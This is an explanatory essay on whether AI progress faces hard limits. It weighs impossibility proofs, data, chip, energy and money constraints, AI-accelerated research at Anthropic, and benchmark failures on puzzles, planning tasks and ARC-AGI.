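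Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. The reduction would use it as follows:

1. Give the method samples from the puzzle instead of examples of human behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

Ingenia's method could be used to solve the puzzle quickly, so if the puzzle has no fast solution, the method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that an AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call present systems "decoys".

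Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the first step. Ingenia's method only had to learn human behaviour, but the reduction requires it to learn whatever data the puzzle contains. That data could be almost anything a program can generate quickly, including the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. Human behaviour is far more orderly: chess players, for instance, make legal moves. A method could therefore learn well from people and still fail on the puzzle, without contradiction.

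Guerzhoy's test of the proof needs no advanced mathematics. He replaces "human behaviour" with "the right labels for photographs in ImageNet", a large image collection, and the proof works exactly as before. It would then show that no method can learn to label these photographs, but neural networks had learned to do so by 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

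The surviving result is that, in the worst case, no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce. Computer scientists had known this in some form since the 1980s. To reach a conclusion about AGI, someone would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns. According to Guerzhoy, this would require a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The networks that learned ImageNet had a structure well suited to images, and nobody has proved that a network can't have one suited to human behaviour.

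The argument avoids one common weakness because it requires only performance slightly better than chance. But this low bar makes it harder to reconcile with experience, since language models predict human writing far better than chance, even in long texts. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that apparent human likeness disappears under rigorous tests, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If every success counts as a sign of poor testing, it is hard to see what result could prove them wrong.

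Children also learn human behaviour from a limited number of examples. This suggests that the task is feasible for a learner with the right starting point, but it doesn't prove that a machine could do it, because children start with a brain shaped by evolution and learn through a body and other people. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is achievable, and his reply leaves that question as open as it was before the theorem.

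### A ceiling set by missing information

A paper from July 2026 takes a more moderate position. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that a model's reliability on a task has a ceiling that depends on how much the input reveals about the right output:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone sees the input X, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. Suppose that a patient has one of eight equally likely diseases. This is an uncertainty of three bits, because three yes-or-no questions would identify the disease. If the symptoms leave two equally likely candidates, they have removed two of the three bits, and R* is about 0.67. No model can extract the last bit from the symptoms, however large it is, because processing information can't add to it. (R* is not the share of correct answers,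 since the best possible guess here would be right half the time.)

A blood test that distinguishes the two diseases would raise R* to 1. Majumdar divides the missing information into a part that extra context, such as documents, search results or tool output, can supply and a part that nobody can supply. He argues that creative writing has a permanent gap because the right output depends on taste. For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, the ceiling R* is already 1, so the theorem sets no limit on some of the work where AI has advanced most.

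As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmark results. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models now score about the same, the top scores are close to perfect, while scores on most writing benchmarks have stalled well below the maximum. This fits his theory, but it also fits Marcus's argument that reinforcement learning works best where developers can check the answers.

The ceiling also applies to a doctor with the same information as the model, so it can't show that AI will remain below human level. An AI agent that can order the blood test has a higher ceiling than a model that sees only the first description.

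Majumdar's other results need stronger assumptions. His proof that long outputs become less reliable is a form of the compounding-error argument, and it assumes that errors add up and that later text never undoes them. He also derives a scaling law that includes Hoffmann and colleagues' formula as a special case, assuming that certain patterns in the training data follow power laws and that a network learns them much as a simpler statistical method does. In his version, the avoidable error depends only on whichever is scarcer, data or parameters. He concludes that both sides of the debate about AI "hitting a wall" are partly right, because scaling works, but at different speeds and towards different ceilings for different tasks.

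### Gödel and the complexity of the mind

The best-known argument that minds can do what no machine can comes from the philosopher John Lucas, who published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who developed it from 1989. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of formal rules is rich enough for arithmetic and consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, it leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas and Penrose argue that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, so the mind can't be a machine that follows such rules. But the mathematician knows this only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows how to establish that for rules complicated enough to describe a brain. She has shown only that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true, and a machine can prove that too. Besides, people and language models both contradict themselves,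 so the theorem doesn't directly describe either.

Landgrebe and Smith rely on complexity instead of logic. They argue that intelligent behaviour takes place in open-ended surroundings that never settle into a stable statistical pattern, and that no achievable model can cope with this. The most useful question here is whether success has to be exact. The atmosphere is also too complex to predict exactly, but forecasts for the next few days are good enough to plan by. People act in open-ended surroundings without an exact model of them. The argument therefore depends on showing that a machine would need a kind of accuracy that people manage without.

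### What proofs can establish

Some limits apply to every computer, including any future AI. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Xu and colleagues give another example, Presburger arithmetic, which deals with statements about whole numbers that use only addition and comparison. For any method that can decide all such statements, the number of steps in the worst case grows as an exponential of an exponential of the statement's length. Doubters are right that AI will never overcome these limits, but people can't either, and software can still settle many of the cases that come up in practice.

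Other limits hold only if an unproved conjecture is true. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a superhuman AI can't violate the laws of computational complexity, and they give decrypting a coded message as an example of a hard question. If a code is infeasible to break, the most reliable answer an AI can give is "I don't know". But for most codes in use, nobody has proved that breaking them is infeasible. An AI could find a shortcut that people have missed, which would refute the conjecture without contradicting any theorem.

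## Testing claims that data, computing power, money or ideas will run out

Shortages, unlike mathematical limits, begin at a particular time, which an outsider can often estimate. Many doubters give no estimate. Kebande (2026), in *The End of AI Exponentiation*, argues that AI has been meeting friction since 2025, and lists scarce human-written text, the cost of computing power and the demand for energy among the causes. His table of challenges contains no quantities, so a reader can't tell from it whether any of these will matter in two years or in fifty.

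To work that out, someone has to find the size of the stock, the amount in use and the rate at which use is growing. If use grows by the same factor every year, then

years left = ln(stock ÷ current use) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is only the date at which the present trend must bend. What happens then depends on whether developers have a substitute, and on how much of their progress came from that input in the first place.

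### When the text runs out

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text. Meta had just trained its model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, one-twentieth of that stock, and the largest training sets were growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training set would be as large as the whole stock in about 3.3 years (ln 20 ÷ ln 2.5), in the second half of 2027.

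The stock is hard to measure, and Villalobos and colleagues gave a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. This matters less than one might expect:

| Usable stock (tokens) | Years left if use grows 2.5-fold a year | Years left if use grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 300 trillion | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 trillion | 4.6 | 10.4 |

Doubling the stock adds only nine months at the faster rate, and multiplying it by ten adds two and a half years. So miscounting the world's text or finding a neglected archive would change the expected date only slightly. The growth rate matters much more, and developers choose it each year. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for these uncertainties and expected developers to reach the limit between 2026 and 2032.

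In the 2022 version of their paper, they expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They later pushed the date back because two discoveries had enlarged the usable stock of existing text. Researchers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough to replace books and other carefully edited text, and models turned out to learn from training on the same text several times.

Stanford HAI's 2026 report still gave a range of 2026 to 2032 for when good text would run out, but noted that leading researchers had publicly said it already had. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their training sets. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a loose figure of hundreds of trillions of tokens for today's largest models. If that is right, developers are already close to the middle estimate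 of the stock of text.

Yet Cotra and Denain found a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining, which would be odd if the company were short of data. This evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI measures the loss on its own code, and developers can use machines to make and check new training material for code.

### Substitutes for new text

Training doesn't use text up, so the cheapest substitute is to show the model the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out what repetition is worth. Their fitted formula is

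effective data = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

where U is the amount of distinct text and R the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times as much fresh text as one, which is almost as good as new. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.6 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes an allowance for repetition, so an optimist who cites repeated data as a further way out is counting it twice.

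Developers can also choose their text better. Patel and Han measured how much this has mattered. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a typical published training recipe and a typical public text dataset. They trained small models using different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 dataset had only about nine billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, researchers were filtering the whole web with programs trained to predict which pages would be useful for training.

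This result supports both sides. Progress in pretraining has depended heavily on data, as the doubters say, but much of the gain came from selecting data, which doesn't require anyone to write more. But Patel and Han point out that a developer who filters hard has to train on what is left dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger collection of lower average quality. They also suspect that large models benefit less from careful filtering than the small ones they trained.

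Stanford HAI makes a stronger claim for selection. Its example is Olmo 3.1 Think, which has about a ninetieth as many parameters as xAI's Grok 4 but which it calls comparable to Grok 4 on several benchmarks. But on the mathematics exam it uses to illustrate this, its chart shows 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4. Olmo's score is impressive for its size, but it got about three times as many answers wrong as Grok 4.

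#### Synthetic data and model collapse

Developers can also have models write new training text, known as synthetic data. The usual objection is that models trained on the output of other models get steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. When they gave the models a passage about medieval church building to continue, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

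The main cause is sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model that reproduces that frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, the successor can't learn the fact or pass it on. Rare material disappears first, and each generation adds its own mistakes to those it inherited. In a second version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, and the models deteriorated only slightly.

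Developers keep old data when they train new models, so in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues added each generation's output to all the earlier data. Models collapsed when the output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to it. This was true of small language models and of models that generate images and molecules.

They also proved why this happens for linear regression, a simple statistical method. When each round's data replaces the last, every round adds the same error, so ten rounds produce ten times the error of one. When the data accumulates instead, the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool and adds only 1/i² as much error as the first round. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error.

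The collapse experiment is sound, but developers have no reason to do what it describes. In practice, it matters for the text they collect from now on. According to research that Stanford HAI cites, AI has produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. For a developer who can't tell that content from human writing, the stock of human text has almost stopped growing.

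Even if synthetic data does no harm, it may not be able to replace new human text. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can make up for a shortage of human text in pretraining. Mixing it with real text can speed up training five- to tenfold, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real text alone. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or had a narrow task. The evidence is much more favourable for synthetic data used after pretraining, where it has improved both reasoning and reinforcement learning.

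#### Learning from results instead of text

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage in a different way, since it needs problems and a means of checking the answers, not examples of good writing. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests how much it can add. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies each commit to common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which would affect them much as a shortage of text would. Lorica reports Anthropic's reply that companies would then have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the time to find better training methods.

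Checking then becomes the scarce input. Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that the world has plenty of text but too little independent confirmation that the text is true. They recommend commercial platforms as a source of such confirmation, for example when a payment clears or a parcel arrives. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, but their diagnosis is still useful because it separates fields where a shortage of confirmation is likely from those where it isn't. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests millions of times a day, whereas a judgement about a business strategy may take years to confirm.

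### Chips and electricity

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the largest training run that electricity, chip production, data and the speed of communication between chips would each allow by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit, but they still thought a run of about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations would be feasible, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed.

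Construction has since continued at a pace consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, which is slower than in 2023. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months. Developers of leading models could also take a larger share of existing chips, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. That would be a one-off gain of at most three- to fivefold, and their rivals would want the same chips.

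The trend looks hardest to sustain in electricity use. According to Stanford HAI, AI data centres had a capacity of 13.5 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 29.6 a year later, close to the peak demand of New York state. Chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as they did a decade ago, but that is an improvement of only 26% a year, far less than the growth in computing. If capacity kept doubling every year, it would reach about 950 gigawatts at the end of 2030, roughly twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. Power companies are very unlikely to build that much by then.

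So a doubter can say with some confidence that the growth of computing power will slow within several years. The causes would be cost and construction time, not a fundamental obstacle, and existing data centres would keep running. A war or an earthquake would be harder to predict and could also cut the supply of leading AI chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them.

### Money

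Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

The formula for text also applies here. At fourfold annual growth, spending of $40 billion a year would reach $1 trillion in about 2.3 years, so around the end of 2028 a single company would be spending the equivalent of about 3% of US economic output on computing. Perhaps it could, if it earned even more, but two more years at that pace would raise spending to $16 trillion, so the growth rate has to fall before long.

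Whether investment in AI falls gradually or crashes depends on revenue. Revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* This growth makes the collapse Gary Marcus warns of less likely soon, but companies can still go bankrupt if their costs rise faster than their revenue.

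### Doing more with the same computing power

All of these limits concern how much computing power developers can buy. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures suggesting that this matters less than most people had assumed. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time. Outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish credits many recent gains in ability to better algorithms, not only to more computing power.

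A run of 10^26 operations is about five times what outsiders think GPT-4 needed in 2023. The run that Sevilla and colleagues considered feasible for 2030 is 2,000 times larger. The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

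By a rough calculation, such a run costs less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. The rest of the spending goes on other models, serving customers and experiments. Researchers need the experiments to find out which new algorithms work, which helps to explain why McCandlish still calls computing power an important foundation of AI development.

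Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the pace of such improvement from outside in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed many benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, a developer whose computing power stopped growing could still do in two years what would take 36 times as much computing power today.

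But it would not necessarily continue. Patel and Han's two factors, 12 and 3.7, multiply to about 44 over six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han used public methods, left out reinforcement learning and trained models with at most 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure. The difference in scale may matter most, because some algorithms help only large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger.

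If many improvements are like this, part of what looks like progress in algorithms is a benefit of larger runs, and that part would fade if computing power stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is small for AI companies, because he guesses that they measure their progress every few months, and the size of their runs changes little in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. Until they do, the sixfold figure is best read as the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power is growing fast. It probably overestimates what the pace would be without that growth.

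### Do ideas get harder to find?

Better algorithms come from research, which may have diminishing returns. The standard example is the computer chip. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher achieved far less, presumably because earlier ones had already made the easier improvements. Chips still improved at about the same rate for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers.

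Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that each step forward in AI is harder than the one before, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He is arguing against the theory of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds a better AI, which builds the next one faster still, until progress becomes explosive. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

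As a simplified example, suppose that each improvement in AI helps researchers make another 0.2 times as large, which leads to another 0.2 times as large as that. The total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 times the original improvement. At 0.1 the total is about 1.11. The figure would have to reach 1, which is five or ten times higher, for each improvement to produce another of equal size without outside help. Below 1, AI makes research more productive, but people still have to keep adding money and computing power.

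Naam argues against an explosion in AI progress, but he is easy to misquote as a sceptic about progress itself. He expects it to be "incredibly rapid" by the standards of almost any other technology, and he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. To use his argument to predict a standstill, a doubter would also have to show that the combined research effort of people and machines will stop growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

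### AI as a researcher

Whether machines are adding to that effort can now be partly measured. The amount of code engineers produce is one of the simplest measures, but also one of the worst. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

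A better attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR tests AI systems and studies their risks. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

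METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On those figures, the score would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

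The result surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result also counts against Naam's remark that there was no sign of acceleration. But doubling the pace does not make it self-sustaining, and the result is compatible with ideas getting harder to find, provided that AI is adding effort faster than the difficulty rises.

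The number is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on this point.

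The faster improvement of Anthropic's models may have another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that now includes comments on METR's findings, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because they weren't yet good enough at research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks that causes other than AI help probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now.

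OpenAI's pretraining loss counts somewhat against this explanation. It began to fall faster in February 2026. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect this loss, although larger models might. The next year of data should be more decisive. If Anthropic was only catching up, its pace should settle at about twice the old rate, as OpenAI's did. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the pace should keep rising with each new model, and OpenAI's models should speed up a second time.

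## Testing demonstrations that models fail at a task

Many doubts about AI rest on a demonstration in which a model fails a task that looks easy. Stories of these failures spread because anyone can understand them. Each demonstration shows that one model, with one set of instructions and settings, did not do the task. That is good evidence about what the model is fit for today, but much weaker evidence of a fundamental obstacle, because even after many failures, a single success would still refute the claim that the current approach can't do the task.

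A failure counts for more if it survives these checks:

| What to check | How a failure can mislead |
|---|---|
| Which model, and when | Testers often use a cheap or old model, and papers take months to appear |
| Tools and room to answer | The model might succeed if it could run a program or write a longer answer |
| Whether the task is solvable | Some puzzles have no solution, so even a perfect model would fail |
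| How people do | People may fail too under the same conditions |
| Whether newer models fail less | A low score may be rising fast |

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which newspapers soon covered. The paper tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. In one, the player swaps two rows of checkers. In another, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. In a third, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

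The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the largest disc, the player must first move all the smaller ones to the spare peg, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n discs need at least 2^n − 1 moves. Five discs need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

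Most of the tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that answer without reasoning first. On easy puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better. On harder ones the reasoning versions did better, but beyond a certain size both scored almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus called the result bad news for anyone who hoped that reasoning would get language models back on track.

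### Which objections hold

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by the model Claude Opus. One of its objections was plainly right. The river puzzle has no solution when the boat has three seats and there are six or more pairs of actors and agents, so the Apple team had marked models down for not solving puzzles that had no solution. The team dropped those cases from a revised version of its paper, but pointed out that models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

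Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. The model succeeded even with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. That case takes many crossings but is easy, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

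Lawsen also objected that long answers don't fit within the 64,000-token limit. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. The objection holds for 13 discs or more, and the Apple team also removed those cases. But the models were already failing at seven to nine discs, where the answer takes 5,000 tokens or less. Lawsen concedes this, and argues that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have.

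This was partly true. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) sorted Hanoi failures into attempts that went wrong and cases where the model gave up and wrote that the task was too long for it. Giving up accounted for 73% of failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% of those by DeepSeek-R1, the two models Apple had relied on most. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 11%. A little extra training on solutions without such statements reduced giving up by more than half.

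A model that gives up might still have failed if it had carried on. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the problem of length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight discs. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. So the models made real mistakes, and limits on one-pass computation don't explain them, because the models were writing their moves down.

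Whether such mistakes amount to a collapse of reasoning is another matter. Suppose that a model gets every move right with the same probability, however many discs there are:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost zero | 2% |

The 99% column, plotted against the number of discs, would look like a sudden collapse, although the model is no worse at any single move. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple calculation fits real errors badly because the errors are related to one another. Their formula, in which small errors build up until they cross a threshold, fitted most of the eight repetitive tasks they tried but failed completely on one. Accumulating errors also don't easily explain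 why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong earlier with 12 discs than with 10.

Lawsen's last objection was that the models should have been free to write a program. When asked for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote it correctly, though Lawsen ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that using a tool doesn't show anything about a model's own reasoning. They are right if the question is whether a model can carry out a long procedure without tools. But few people could dictate 255 moves without a mistake either, and an engineer who needed the list would write the program. The current approach includes tools, so a claim about its limits has to cover models that use them.

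Language models have overcome this failure even without a program that solves the puzzle. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had models complete a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system prompts for one move at a time, in a fresh conversation, discards badly formatted answers, and repeats the prompt until one answer is several votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a lead of four votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in 96 million. All million moves would then be correct about 99% of the time. Fairly small models without special reasoning training were enough. However, people had decided in advance how to split up the task, which is much harder to do for a task less regular than the Tower of Hanoi.

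Newer models also get further by themselves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reported results for six models on nine kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, but scores still dropped sharply at the higher difficulty levels. Some drop is expected, since anyone working by hand will eventually make a mistake. A more informative measure is how far the point at which scores drop shifts from one generation of models to the next.

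Oddly, GPT-5 Pro solved Sudoku in their tests only at the easiest level, where four of the six models failed, yet it solved related logic problems at all six levels. This may be partly because models had to return the Sudoku grid as a string of 81 characters. Both leading models in this test are now about a year old, and anyone with a subscription can try eight discs on a current model, with and without tools.

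### Planning

A group at Arizona State University had been making the broader claim for years that language models can't plan. In PlanBench, the group's 2022 benchmark, a model must produce a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal, such as a particular arrangement of blocks. Some versions rename the actions and objects but keep the same rules, so that a model can no longer rely on familiar phrases.

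In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati wrote in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that progress on planning had been surprisingly slow. The exception was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which did far better than any other model but remained well short of a full score. It was also expensive, and according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), an ordinary model could sometimes match it for much less money if a separate program checked its plans.

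PlanBench is now close to solved. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, averages about 97% on four sets of its tasks, disguised ones included, as *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports. The benchmark was never very demanding, since its block problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They allowed no tools, and compared the models with specialised planning programs that had won an international competition:

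| Planner | Released | Solved | Solved when disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 245 | 231 |
| Best specialised program | 2023 | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 reasons before answering, while GPT-4.1 does not, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute the large improvement to training for reasoning. So the Arizona group was right about the models it had tested, and overcoming the failure took a new training method, not just a larger model. The group noticed the change early, treating o1 as a new kind of model. Someone who kept quoting its older results in 2025 would have been badly wrong within months.

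The specialised programs still solve many of these tasks in seconds on a single processor core, while a language model needs a large cluster of chips. They are also far better at finding the shortest possible plan, which Corrêa and colleagues did not require.

### ARC-AGI

The researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to test how well AI learns something new. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that runs the benchmark, every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low score at launch is therefore expected, because the designers look for tasks that current models fail.

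Even specialists can miss how quickly such scores change. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, put language models below 20% on the ARC-AGI-2 test and took this as a sign that knowledge and flexible reasoning are separate. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

The third version came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player must find out by trial what the controls do and what the goal is. Scores depend on how many actions an AI needs compared with people. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI in 100, so the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%. An AI can therefore finish levels and still score near zero.

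The first scores were very low all the same. The blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, was surprised to find two of the best models of the time below 1%. The gap closed within about half a year:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
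| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The test set-up accounts for part of the jump. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scores at most 62.7% when it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 would beat Claude Opus 5 with similar general settings, which implies a score above 30% instead of 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings if every customer can use them and testers report them, but ruled out software built for the benchmark. Even the 62.7% from the stricter set-up is far above any score from the spring models.

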